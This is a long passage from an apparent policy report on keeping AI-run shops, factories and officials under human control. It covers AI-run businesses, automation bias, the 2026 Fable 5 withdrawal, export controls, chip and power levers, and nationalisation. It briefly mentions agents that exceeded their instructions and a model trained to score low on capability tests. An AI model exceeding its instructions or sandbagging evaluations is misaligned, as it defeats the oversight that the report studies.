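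Andon Labs held back when a mistake would cost it a little money, and its people stepped in and protected the staff when somebody's job was at stake. That policy is sensible, but it fits poorly with the company's Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, which calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage". The profile instead promotes research on AI control, meaning technical measures that limit what an untrustworthy AI can do.

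The shop workers also overrule Luna. Luna planned to have no price labels, so that customers would have to ask it for every price by telephone. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reports that the staff put up labels anyway, though Luna still sets the prices. Felix Carson, who works there, told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, which Slashdot quotes, "It's almost like I'm running the store". He sometimes ignores an order to check the back room because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended.

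Kulveit and colleagues argue that human staff restrain institutions by not carrying out bad orders to the letter, and these workers are the kind of staff they have in mind. Carson has no formal duty to oversee Luna, but he can do it because he is in the room, knows how a shop works and has an employer that won't dismiss him merely at the AI's request. A motor factory staffed by robots would have no worker in that position.

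### What the shop and the café earned

Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Schäfer reports that after about four months it had sold 800 items for roughly $25,000, while the AI had cost about $26,000 to run. That averages about $31 in revenue and $32.50 in computing costs per item, excluding the cost of the goods.

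About $62,000 of the original $100,000 remained. If the shop's revenue went back into the account, total spending was about $63,000, with $26,000 going to computing and $37,000 to everything else.

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in the same month and put an agent called Mona, which used Google's Gemini, in charge. Mona did well at starting the business. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that it arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained permits for outdoor seating. It did worse at routine ordering, buying 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins and forgetting the bread on some days. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, reports that it also ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. Andon Labs suspects that the cause was the limited context window, the amount of text a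 model can take into account at once. When the record of an earlier order drops out of the window, the agent may order the same thing again.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that by May the café had sold about $5,700 worth of food and drink and had less than $5,000 left of its budget of more than $21,000, though much of the spending was on one-time costs. The café still does not make a profit. On most days it makes fewer than ten sales, and on many of those days Mona's computing costs at least as much as the café takes in, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

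The losses are weak evidence about what AI can do at its best. Many human-run shops and cafés fail too, the San Francisco rent is high, and in August Luna still used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have overtaken. Technews reports that Andon Labs has seen both agents improve with each better model and expects them to become profitable. But each trial used a different business as well as a different model, so the trials don't measure the rate of improvement.

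The losses matter for policy because Luna and Mona need somebody to keep paying their bills, so Andon Labs can close either business simply by stopping. Backers can't shut down an agent this way once it earns more than it spends. The office vending machines were making a profit by the end of 2025, at least with customers who weren't trying to make them fail.

### Factories that run in the dark

A "lights-out" factory needs so few people on the floor that it could operate with the lights off. Such factories long predate today's AI. FANUC, a Japanese robot maker, has had robots building other robots since 2001, sometimes unattended for weeks. The machines follow programs that engineers wrote. A robot arm repeats the same path, and a controller stops the line if a part is missing. FANUC's managers decide which robots to build, how many to make and what to charge.

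Newer plants add AI to some of these steps. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, opened a phone factory in Beijing in 2024 that can run around the clock and make about ten million phones a year. Xiaomi says its software detects faults and adjusts the production process by itself. Midea, a Chinese appliance maker, announced in 2025 that 14 AI agents at its washing-machine factory in Jingzhou covered 38 production tasks, in areas such as planning and quality control.

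The division of labour in plants like these is roughly as follows:

- Fixed programs move the robot arms, conveyor belts and machine tools, and trigger most safety stops.
- AI inspects products through cameras, predicts breakdowns and, in the most advanced plants, reschedules work when an order changes.
- People choose the products, suppliers and prices, approve investments, and repair whatever the robots can't.

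Most published figures about these factories come from their owners, who have a reason to make them sound advanced. Even by the owners' accounts, the factories are at the first stage, in which AI schedules the work and people run the business. The Midea plant may be moving towards the second stage in its internal operations, since its agents coordinate with each other, but Midea's managers still decide whether to make washing machines.

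Luna makes a shop's business decisions but depends on people for almost all physical work, while the factories need few people for physical work but leave business decisions to humans. No well-documented plant combines AI management with automated production, so nobody knows whether an agent that over-orders supplies for a shop would do better or worse running an automated factory, where its mistakes would cost more.

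Even with no AI in charge, a lights-out factory has nobody on the floor to strike or refuse a dangerous instruction.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, presented an AI called Diella as a member of his cabinet. He said it would take over public tenders and make them free of corruption. The National Agency for Information Society had developed Diella with Microsoft, and since January the system had been helping people obtain official documents through the government's website.

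Diella is called a minister, but legally it is software that advises or assists officials, and Prime Minister Rama answers for it. The presidential decree on the new government made him responsible for creating and operating the virtual minister, and did not make Diella a legal person. Albania's constitution reserves ministerial posts for people who could be elected to parliament, which means adult citizens, and the opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. Officials at the purchasing body must still approve public contracts.

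There is no well-documented case of Diella awarding a contract by itself. In October 2025 Rama announced 83 more AI assistants, one for each member of parliament from his Socialist Party, to follow debates and brief them. In December a court put the head and deputy head of the agency that built Diella under house arrest while anti-corruption prosecutors investigated whether tenders had been rigged.

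The allegations are against people and don't concern any decision by Diella. But the case exposes a weakness in the idea of an incorruptible AI official, because whoever writes the tender criteria, supplies the data and maintains the software can influence the result without bribing the minister. Giving the decision to AI may only shift the opportunity for corruption to the agency that runs it, where fewer outsiders know what to look for.

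Albanian voters can still remove Rama, and his successor can switch Diella off, at least while officials know how to judge tenders themselves.

### Europe's rules on human oversight

All these cases depend on a human who has the duty and the power to intervene. The EU's AI Act requires this for uses it classes as high-risk. Developers must design such systems so that overseers can understand their limits, notice when they go wrong, disregard their output and stop them safely. Organisations using the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

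These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruiting, dismissing and monitoring workers, so it would cover much of what Mona does as an employer in Stockholm. It doesn't include buying copper or setting motor prices. An AI could therefore manage most of the business side of the motor factory without triggering the oversight duty. Awarding public contracts isn't on the list either, so the duty wouldn't automatically cover an AI like Diella even if Albania joined the EU.

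The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers machines used in factories. Machines that change their own behaviour through learning must stay within a defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at all times to keep them safe. Autonomous vehicles and other mobile machines need a function that lets a supervisor stop them remotely where this is relevant to safety. An inspector could test these powers in an afternoon by asking someone to stop a robot. But the regulation is about preventing injuries, so it gives nobody the power to overrule an AI's business decisions, such as buying competitors.

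### Do overseers notice machine errors?

In laboratory experiments, people have often failed to catch a computer's mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer meant to alert them to important events. When it failed, they missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students who had no computer and watched the dials themselves. The students were not pilots, but professionals make similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. When the suggestion was right, about 80% of the classifications were correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

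Better AI can make people less careful. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), 181 recruiters judged job applications with AI advice of varying quality. Those who knew their AI was very good put in less effort and judged less accurately than those with a weaker one. If this holds elsewhere, the people overseeing a motor factory would pay the least attention once its AI was reliable enough to run everything.

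From 2014, public job centres in Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but did so in only about 0.6% of cases. That low rate suggests that many clerks treated the software's answer as final, but it doesn't prove that they missed errors, since the software might usually have been right.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff use software that scores risk to help them decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. They had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, which gave them other reasons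 to doubt the score.

Human oversight can work, then, if the overseers know the job and have information that doesn't come from the AI. Handing the job to an AI tends to remove both. A director who sees one page of figures a month, prepared by the factory's AI, is in a much worse position than the Allegheny staff.

The amount of work is another obstacle. Suppose the AI at the motor factory makes 2,000 decisions a day and a person needs two minutes to check one. Checking them all would take 67 hours a day, or more than eight full-time workers. One person could check a random 5% in a little over three hours. If one decision in a thousand were seriously wrong, the AI would make two such errors a day, and the sample would include one about every ten days. An overseer who recognised half of the errors would find one every twenty days. Checking only large purchases and irreversible decisions would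 be more efficient, provided the AI couldn't split a large purchase into small ones. AI companies reported in 2026 that some of their agents had exceeded their instructions, so a regulator should allow for this possibility.

Ben Green studied 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concludes that requiring human oversight can make matters worse by lending legitimacy to flawed systems. He would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm, which is a better rule than merely requiring a human to be present. Inspectors could apply the same test to an AI-run factory by secretly planting errors, such as a false invoice or a faulty safety reading, and counting how many the human manager catches.

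### What supervised trials leave untested

Andon Labs can close its shop at any time, and the customers will buy their candles elsewhere. The trials confirm that people can stop an AI nobody depends on, which was already fairly clear, but they can't show whether a government would close AI-run factories that supply the country's hospitals.

The people running these trials also watch the AI unusually closely. They want to find mistakes and they publish the shop's finances, and journalists visit to look for more mistakes. A company that uses AI to save money on managers has less reason to watch it. Andon Labs may soon help to produce such companies. In September it announced Pion, a platform on which outsiders can hand a business to AI agents, and opened a waiting list. According to Technews, Andon Labs accepts that many unattended businesses could cause more accidents, and wants strong automated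 monitoring in place first. Researchers would learn things from many businesses that they can't learn from one gift shop, but only if somebody records the failures as carefully as Andon Labs has recorded Mona's.

Finally, one organisation controls all the agents in each of these trials. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes this from two harder situations: agents from several organisations that share agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. In these situations, failures can arise from how agents interact, and no single organisation can fix them. Andon Labs can correct Luna if it orders too many candles, but if the agents of a thousand motor factories respond to one another's orders by hoarding copper, the price of copper could triple even if each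 factory's manager oversees its agents well. A regulator would need the power to see and limit trades across the whole market, which no shop trial has tested.

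## What governments have done to restrain AI and industry

In June 2026 the United States government used a single letter to make Anthropic switch off an AI model that the company had released to hundreds of millions of people. No government has yet had to take a factory away from an AI, so the rest of the evidence comes from controls on chips and electricity, and from older disputes with human-owned companies.

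### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On Friday afternoon the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter suspended access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day.

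The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor flaws. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company gave eight other models the most worrying task in the report, showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. All eight managed it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the letter contained no details that outsiders could use to check them.

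Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Both models returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

The legal power came from a 2018 export control law, under which the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting a particular item. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation a new regulation needs. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that no other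 department had to review the letter, according to S&P Global (2026).

The law may not cover what the letter did. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, somebody who types a question into Fable receives an answer and never sees the model's weights. The bureau's 2016 guidance excludes merely potential access to a technology, and the bureau has classed cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The letter applied to all foreigners, although one provision it cited is about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China.

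The department's best reply is that a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access gradually transfers the technology. Anthropic itself has complained of this. However, the rules on showing technology to foreigners exempt compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted that existing law covered it.

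### Who could contest the order

Anthropic obeyed the letter and negotiated. Legion LegalTech, a Californian customer whose software team included Canadians working from Canada, brought the first court challenge. It sued eleven days after the order, telling the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later.

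A company that challenges a US export control decision in court has few legal arguments. The US Code exempts these decisions from the provisions that normally let courts overturn arbitrary agency decisions. The company can still argue that the agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it can't win merely by proving that the decision was unreasonable.

A separate dispute shows how long a court can take. In February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The government also ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In April a court hearing one of two parallel cases declined to pause the designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes the judges weighing "financial harm to a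 single private company" against the needs of an army at war.

In the other case, Judge Rita Lin had already issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March against the measures challenged in her court, about a month after the government imposed them. On 27 August she ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record the government filed to justify itself "slim".

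A government can therefore act against an AI company in an afternoon, while a court may take a month to block the action provisionally and six months to rule. This is reassuring for anyone who worries that an AI-owned company would use the courts to delay every order, but much less so for those who worry about how the government might use this power.

### If the motor factory had run on Fable

The order named foreigners, but it would have stopped an American factory with an entirely American staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), told its clients to find every internal tool and autonomous agent that called the models, and to reroute or disable it. A motor company that had prepared could have switched its plant to Claude Opus 4.8, which remained available, and accepted somewhat worse scheduling. A company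 that had built everything around Fable would have been left on a Friday evening, without notice, with no system to manage its plant.

The withdrawal caused relatively little disruption because the models were three days old and good substitutes existed, but it did cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing them. If thousands of factories had used Fable for five years, officials would probably have hesitated much longer before withdrawing it. Governments could keep this option open by requiring every AI-run plant to prove once a year that it can operate for a month on another developer's model or under human managers. Companies would dislike the expense, but some would want a fallback anyway after what happened in June.

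The order also relied on Anthropic's staff to carry it out on Anthropic's servers, so it would not have had the same effect on a factory running its own downloaded copy of a model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. Thorlin (2026) writes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the US federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. An official who wanted to stop such a factory would have to target its machines or its electricity.

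### A voluntary framework that works like licensing

President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, ten days before the letter. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they offer the model to "trusted partners", whom they choose with officials. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) notes that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor sets a date by which everyone else may use the model.

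All of this is formally optional, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) stresses, and the order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that the arrangement could still "harden into de facto compliance expectations".

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. In early July, the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. When a congressman asked Kessler that month how the government could make the next developer cooperate, he answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

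In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner had set out the reasoning in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress. No single step created a licence, but a developer that has watched a rival lose its best model overnight will treat the next official request as an order. The Foundation for American Innovation, which is not one of the administration's opponents on the left, had already described the executive order in *What Should Be Done* (2026) as an involuntary system of prior approval.

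"Licensing" fairly describes the system's effect on the biggest developers, although the evidence is one forced withdrawal and one limited release. Unlike an ordinary licence, the system has no published standard, deadline or right of appeal. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the campaign group Protect Democracy has sued for information about it.

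The system also needs enough people who can judge a model. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained that the government had not hired the necessary experts and was making decisions with an "almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. Kessler's bureau has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

Approval before release would do little about the handover of control to AI systems. The NSA's test concerns what a model can do to computer networks, so a model that is bad at hacking could pass, and companies could then put it in charge of every motor factory in the country.

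### Chips, power and permits

Physical levers restrict things that AI needs, such as processors and electricity, so they can work even if an AI company is unwilling to obey. Each becomes weaker at a different point in the handover to AI systems.

| Lever | Who holds it | What it can stop | When it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Countries that make chips or chipmaking machines | Growth in the computing available to AI | When AI-run industry makes its own chips, or a rival state sells them |
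| Grid connections | Grid operators and energy regulators | New data centres and large factories | When the site is connected, or can generate its own power |
| Electricity supply | Utilities acting on a government order | A site that is already running | When the site has its own generators, or hospitals depend on what it makes |
| Building permits | Local and national planning authorities | A factory that nobody has built yet | When the factory is finished, or a special economic zone waives the permit |

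The United States has used chip controls longest. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the processors used to train and run AI (Forecast International, *Echoes of Export Control Past*, 2026). Four years later, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, November 2026). China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips need more energy for the same work.

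The comparison is consistent with the controls having worked but doesn't prove they did, since Huawei might have trailed Nvidia even without them. It also covers only two sites rather than the two countries as a whole.

Chip controls are too slow for an emergency because they affect only new chips. If the computing used by AI-run industry were doubling every year and a government stopped all deliveries for a year, the industry would end up with half the computing it had expected, but no less than it started with. Chip controls therefore work best as a limit on growth. They will probably remain usable longer than most levers, because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. This gives the Dutch government control over part of the lever, and Washington needs its agreement to use that part.

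Electricity supply is already limiting AI, though nobody decided that it should. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would double their electricity consumption to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The agency found that delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging are holding back growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support, so developers won't build all of them. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, so the projection implies a doubling time of almost five years. Binder's model, in which AI-run industry doubles roughly every year, would need power stations and power lines to grow much faster.

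A queue for grid connections gives a government unusual bargaining power over everyone waiting in it. Regulators could refuse to connect a large site unless its owner installed a switch that regulators could operate from outside the site. Texas already does something similar to protect its grid. A 2025 law requires new users that draw 75 megawatts or more to have equipment that lets the grid operator cut their supply in an emergency. The operator may do this to prevent a blackout, but not because an AI has ignored a safety inspector, so legislators would have to extend the law to cover such cases.

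Companies can avoid the queue for grid connections by generating their own power. xAI ran gas turbines at its first Colossus data centre in Memphis for months before the county issued an air permit for them in July 2025. Gas turbines still need a pipeline, which somebody can close. Solar panels and batteries need no fuel deliveries, so a factory that made its own panels would be the hardest to cut off from a distance, but it would cover a lot of land that officials could enter.

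In a dispute with one factory, the local substation is a better place to cut power than the data centre that hosts the factory's AI. Cutting off the motor factory stops its robots and harms only its customers, but a shutdown at the data centre might stop a thousand other businesses, and the factory could switch to a data centre abroad.

### When President Truman seized the steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike, so President Harry Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, the secretary of commerce, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that the president could not seize private property in this way without authority from Congress. Truman returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for seven weeks.

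Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when it goes against Congress's wishes. In 1947 Congress considered and rejected giving presidents a power to seize factories during labour disputes. It allowed some requisitioning of property under the Defense Production Act of 1950 but let that part of the law lapse in 1953. A president who wanted to seize AI-run factories would therefore be in much the same position as Truman unless Congress passed a new law first.

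Truman's seizure was easy to carry out because it changed so little inside the mills. Sawyer asked the companies' presidents to keep running them for the government, and the same managers came to work the next morning. If the motor factory belonged to a company run by an AI, officials would have to choose between leaving that AI in charge, which would make the seizure mostly symbolic, and bringing in people who had never run the plant. To take real control, the government would need engineers who had practised running the plant, access to the machines' control systems, and a copy of the production data that the AI couldn't withhold.

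An AI's company would have more legal protection if it owned the factory the AI runs. When an AI only controls a factory, the government can order the human-owned company to replace the AI and owes the AI nothing. The shareholders might claim for lost profits, but they keep the plant. Once the AI's company owns the factory, removing the AI means taking property from a legal person. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution entitles companies as well as people to just compensation for property that the government takes for public use. If legislators let an AI own a company, the government would probably have to pay for any property it later took from that company.

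### Buying, splitting and dissolving an AI company

Compulsory purchase is slow mainly when the owner disputes the price. Under an American statute of 1931, the federal government can deposit the price it estimates with a court and take ownership immediately, and judges settle the final sum later. Congress must already have authorised the purpose and provided the money. Governments can also use compulsory purchase to spread ownership. In Hawaii, 72 private landowners once held 47% of all the land, and a state law of 1967 allowed officials to buy plots from large landowners and sell them to the people who lived there. The Supreme Court did not uphold the law until 1984.

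The valuation date could greatly affect what a government pays to nationalise a fast-growing industry. Britain nationalised its aircraft makers and shipbuilders in 1977 and paid their owners what the companies had been worth in the six months to February 1974. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the owners' claims that this was too little in 1986. If AI-run industry doubled in value every year, moving the valuation date back by three years would cut the price to an eighth. A legislature could set the date in advance, when the companies are still small and their owners have less money to fight it.

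Compulsory purchase might be unaffordable, even at a low price, if AI companies owned much of the economy. If they were worth twice a country's annual output and the state raised 30% of output in tax, buying them all would take nearly seven years of tax revenue. The AI companies could then use the cash to build new factories. Compulsory purchase can recover a factory that the public needs, such as the only maker of motors for ambulances, but it doesn't reduce an AI's wealth.

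Breaking up a company needs no compensation in the same sense, but it requires a lawsuit. The federal government sued Standard Oil, which dominated American oil refining, in 1906, and the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911. The government sued the telephone company AT&T in 1974, and the company split in 1984. An industry that doubled every year would grow about 23-fold during the first case and about 550-fold during the second.

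Splitting an AI company might also change less than it appears to. Standard Oil became 34 companies, but its shareholders received shares in all of them, so the same people still owned the industry. If one AI managed 34 motor companies, they would also have the same decision-maker. Even separate copies of one model might set similar prices without communicating, much as the two agents in Anthropic's office shop had the same blind spots. A court would have to order the new companies to use different models and have different owners, and find someone able to check that they complied.

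Dissolution ends a company, and a court-appointed receiver can sell its assets. Delaware's draft law would let an official order an AIC to dissolve without going to court first, but only within its trial scheme. Elsewhere, the first difficulty is that companies can move. In 1892 Ohio's supreme court ordered the state's Standard Oil company to leave the trust that controlled it, but the business eventually regrouped under a holding company in New Jersey, where the laws were friendlier. The second difficulty is finding a buyer that is not run by AI. If other AI-run companies were the highest bidders for the motor factory, the sale would transfer it from one AI to another. To return it to human control, lawmakers would have to exclude such bidders and accept a lower price, or provide public money to buy it.

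### Six weeks of delay, and a proposed ban

Developers can also restrain themselves. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Smaller-scale research continues.

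In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project modelled the six-week training delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of its length. If the effects simply added up, a government would need around twelve such delays to gain one month, and it may need two years to pass a major law. The delay therefore gives legislators almost no extra time, though it could still be worthwhile for Anthropic, which may end up with a safer model.

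Other developers have less reason to pause if only one does. A report summarised by Fudan University concluded that a laboratory that pauses alone falls behind its competitors without making the world much safer. Many people inside the industry seem to agree. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI developers, including Amodei, asked the American government to support an international effort to slow AI development. Critics replied that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the companies could stop themselves, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). The criticism is fair when applied to each company's leaders, but it overlooks that no company can stop its rivals.

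A law could bind every American developer at once. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont put forward a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at thinking. Jackson's reasoning in the steel case suggests that a ban passed by Congress would be legally stronger than a letter that stretches the export rules. A ban would also protect other levers, because inspectors and judges are more likely to succeed against an AI that can't easily outwit them.

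Any such ban has to define superintelligence by something officials can measure before a developer has built it. Test scores could serve as a warning, but a developer might stop just below the threshold or train a model to do badly on the test. Limits on the computing used in training are easier to check, although they become outdated as methods improve. A ban on superintelligence would also still allow much of the handover, because an AI could manage the motor factory, or own it through a company, without being superintelligent.

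### Emergency powers in one person's hands

The powers that could stop a dangerous AI quickly could also help a president control the economy. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that names the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" and gives it the newest models before an election, while refusing them to the Democrats. An administration could also hold back one company's model and approve one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Since the framework is secret, the public might never learn of either decision. Judge Lin found that the same administration had used a national security power to punish a critic, which makes such abuse more plausible.

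Just Security adds that large companies may like this arrangement. A firm with good access to the White House can help write the rules for trusted partners and keep smaller competitors out. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to individual companies.

The Center for American Progress accepts that the June withdrawal may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. It regards two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at this. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous models, but with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

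Such safeguards need not delay an order, which could take effect at once and lapse after three weeks unless a court confirmed it on published evidence. This limit would have changed nothing in June, because Anthropic's models were unavailable for only 19 days. If the dispute had continued, the government would have had to persuade a judge in time or lose the restriction, even if nobody had sued. The law would also have to stop a president from reissuing the same order under a new name. Jackson suspected that the framers left general emergency powers out of the constitution because they feared these "would tend to kindle emergencies".

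A power to stop an AI is safer than a power to command it. The Commerce Department could only take Fable away from its users, whereas Truman wanted the mills to keep producing steel. A president who could seize AI-run factories and give their AI new instructions would gain a workforce that never strikes. If AI had also replaced many of the soldiers and clerks who could refuse a bad order, he would need very few people to cooperate. Legislators could let the executive suspend an AI system but require a legislative vote before anyone in government directs one.

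### Rival states

Restraint at home may help competitors abroad. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releasing and exporting American models could slow innovation and help Chinese developers win. The Fable case partly supports this warning. If Anthropic's tests are right, anyone could have got the ability that worried the government from Kimi K2.7 during the 19 days.

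Competition between countries affects each lever differently. A strict rule about factories may lead investors to build the next one elsewhere. A country that limits AI training falls behind if others don't do the same. Chip controls slow the rival instead, but they also give it a strong reason to develop its own chips, which would eventually make the controls ineffective. The gap Epoch AI found is large enough to give the United States some room to slow down, although nobody can convert 7% of the computing capacity at one site into a lead in months.

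The report that Fudan University summarises proposes a pause that would bind the leading laboratories in several countries only if all of them joined and could verify one another's compliance. Inspectors can find a data centre as large as Colossus 2 from its electricity use alone, and few factories can make the chips it needs. Verification will become much harder if AI-run industry starts making its own chips and power at thousands of smaller sites, so governments that want such an agreement have a reason to negotiate one before that happens.

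## Taxing and sharing AI-held wealth, and the experience of resource-rich states

Governments can tax an AI-run industry's income or limit what it owns, as well as cut off its chips or electricity. Taxes and ownership limits determine who gets the money and affect how much a government needs its people. A state funded by oil, the nearest existing comparison to one funded by AI, needs only a few thousand skilled workers, a pipeline and soldiers to guard it.

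### How much oil weakens democracy

Political scientists use the term "resource curse" for the harm that oil and mineral wealth can do to a country. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, describe how oil money keeps autocrats in office. A ruler can use it to keep taxes low and public spending high, which weakens demands for democracy, and to pay the armed forces enough that they will suppress any remaining protests.

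In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this account. They compared countries with their own past, using data going back to 1800, and found no sign that oil made them less democratic. In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross reran the analysis on the same data but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. They found that oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost exactly the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but that after 1980 the other countries did so more than twice as often as oil producers.

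Andersen and Ross think the reason is that governments began to keep the oil profits. Foreign companies took much of the profit until the 1970s, when most oil-exporting countries in the developing world nationalised their oil industries. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Andersen and Ross admit they can't prove this caused the change.

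The measured effect is modest. An extra $2,600 or so of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. The estimate varies too much with the choice of year to be relied on as a precise figure.

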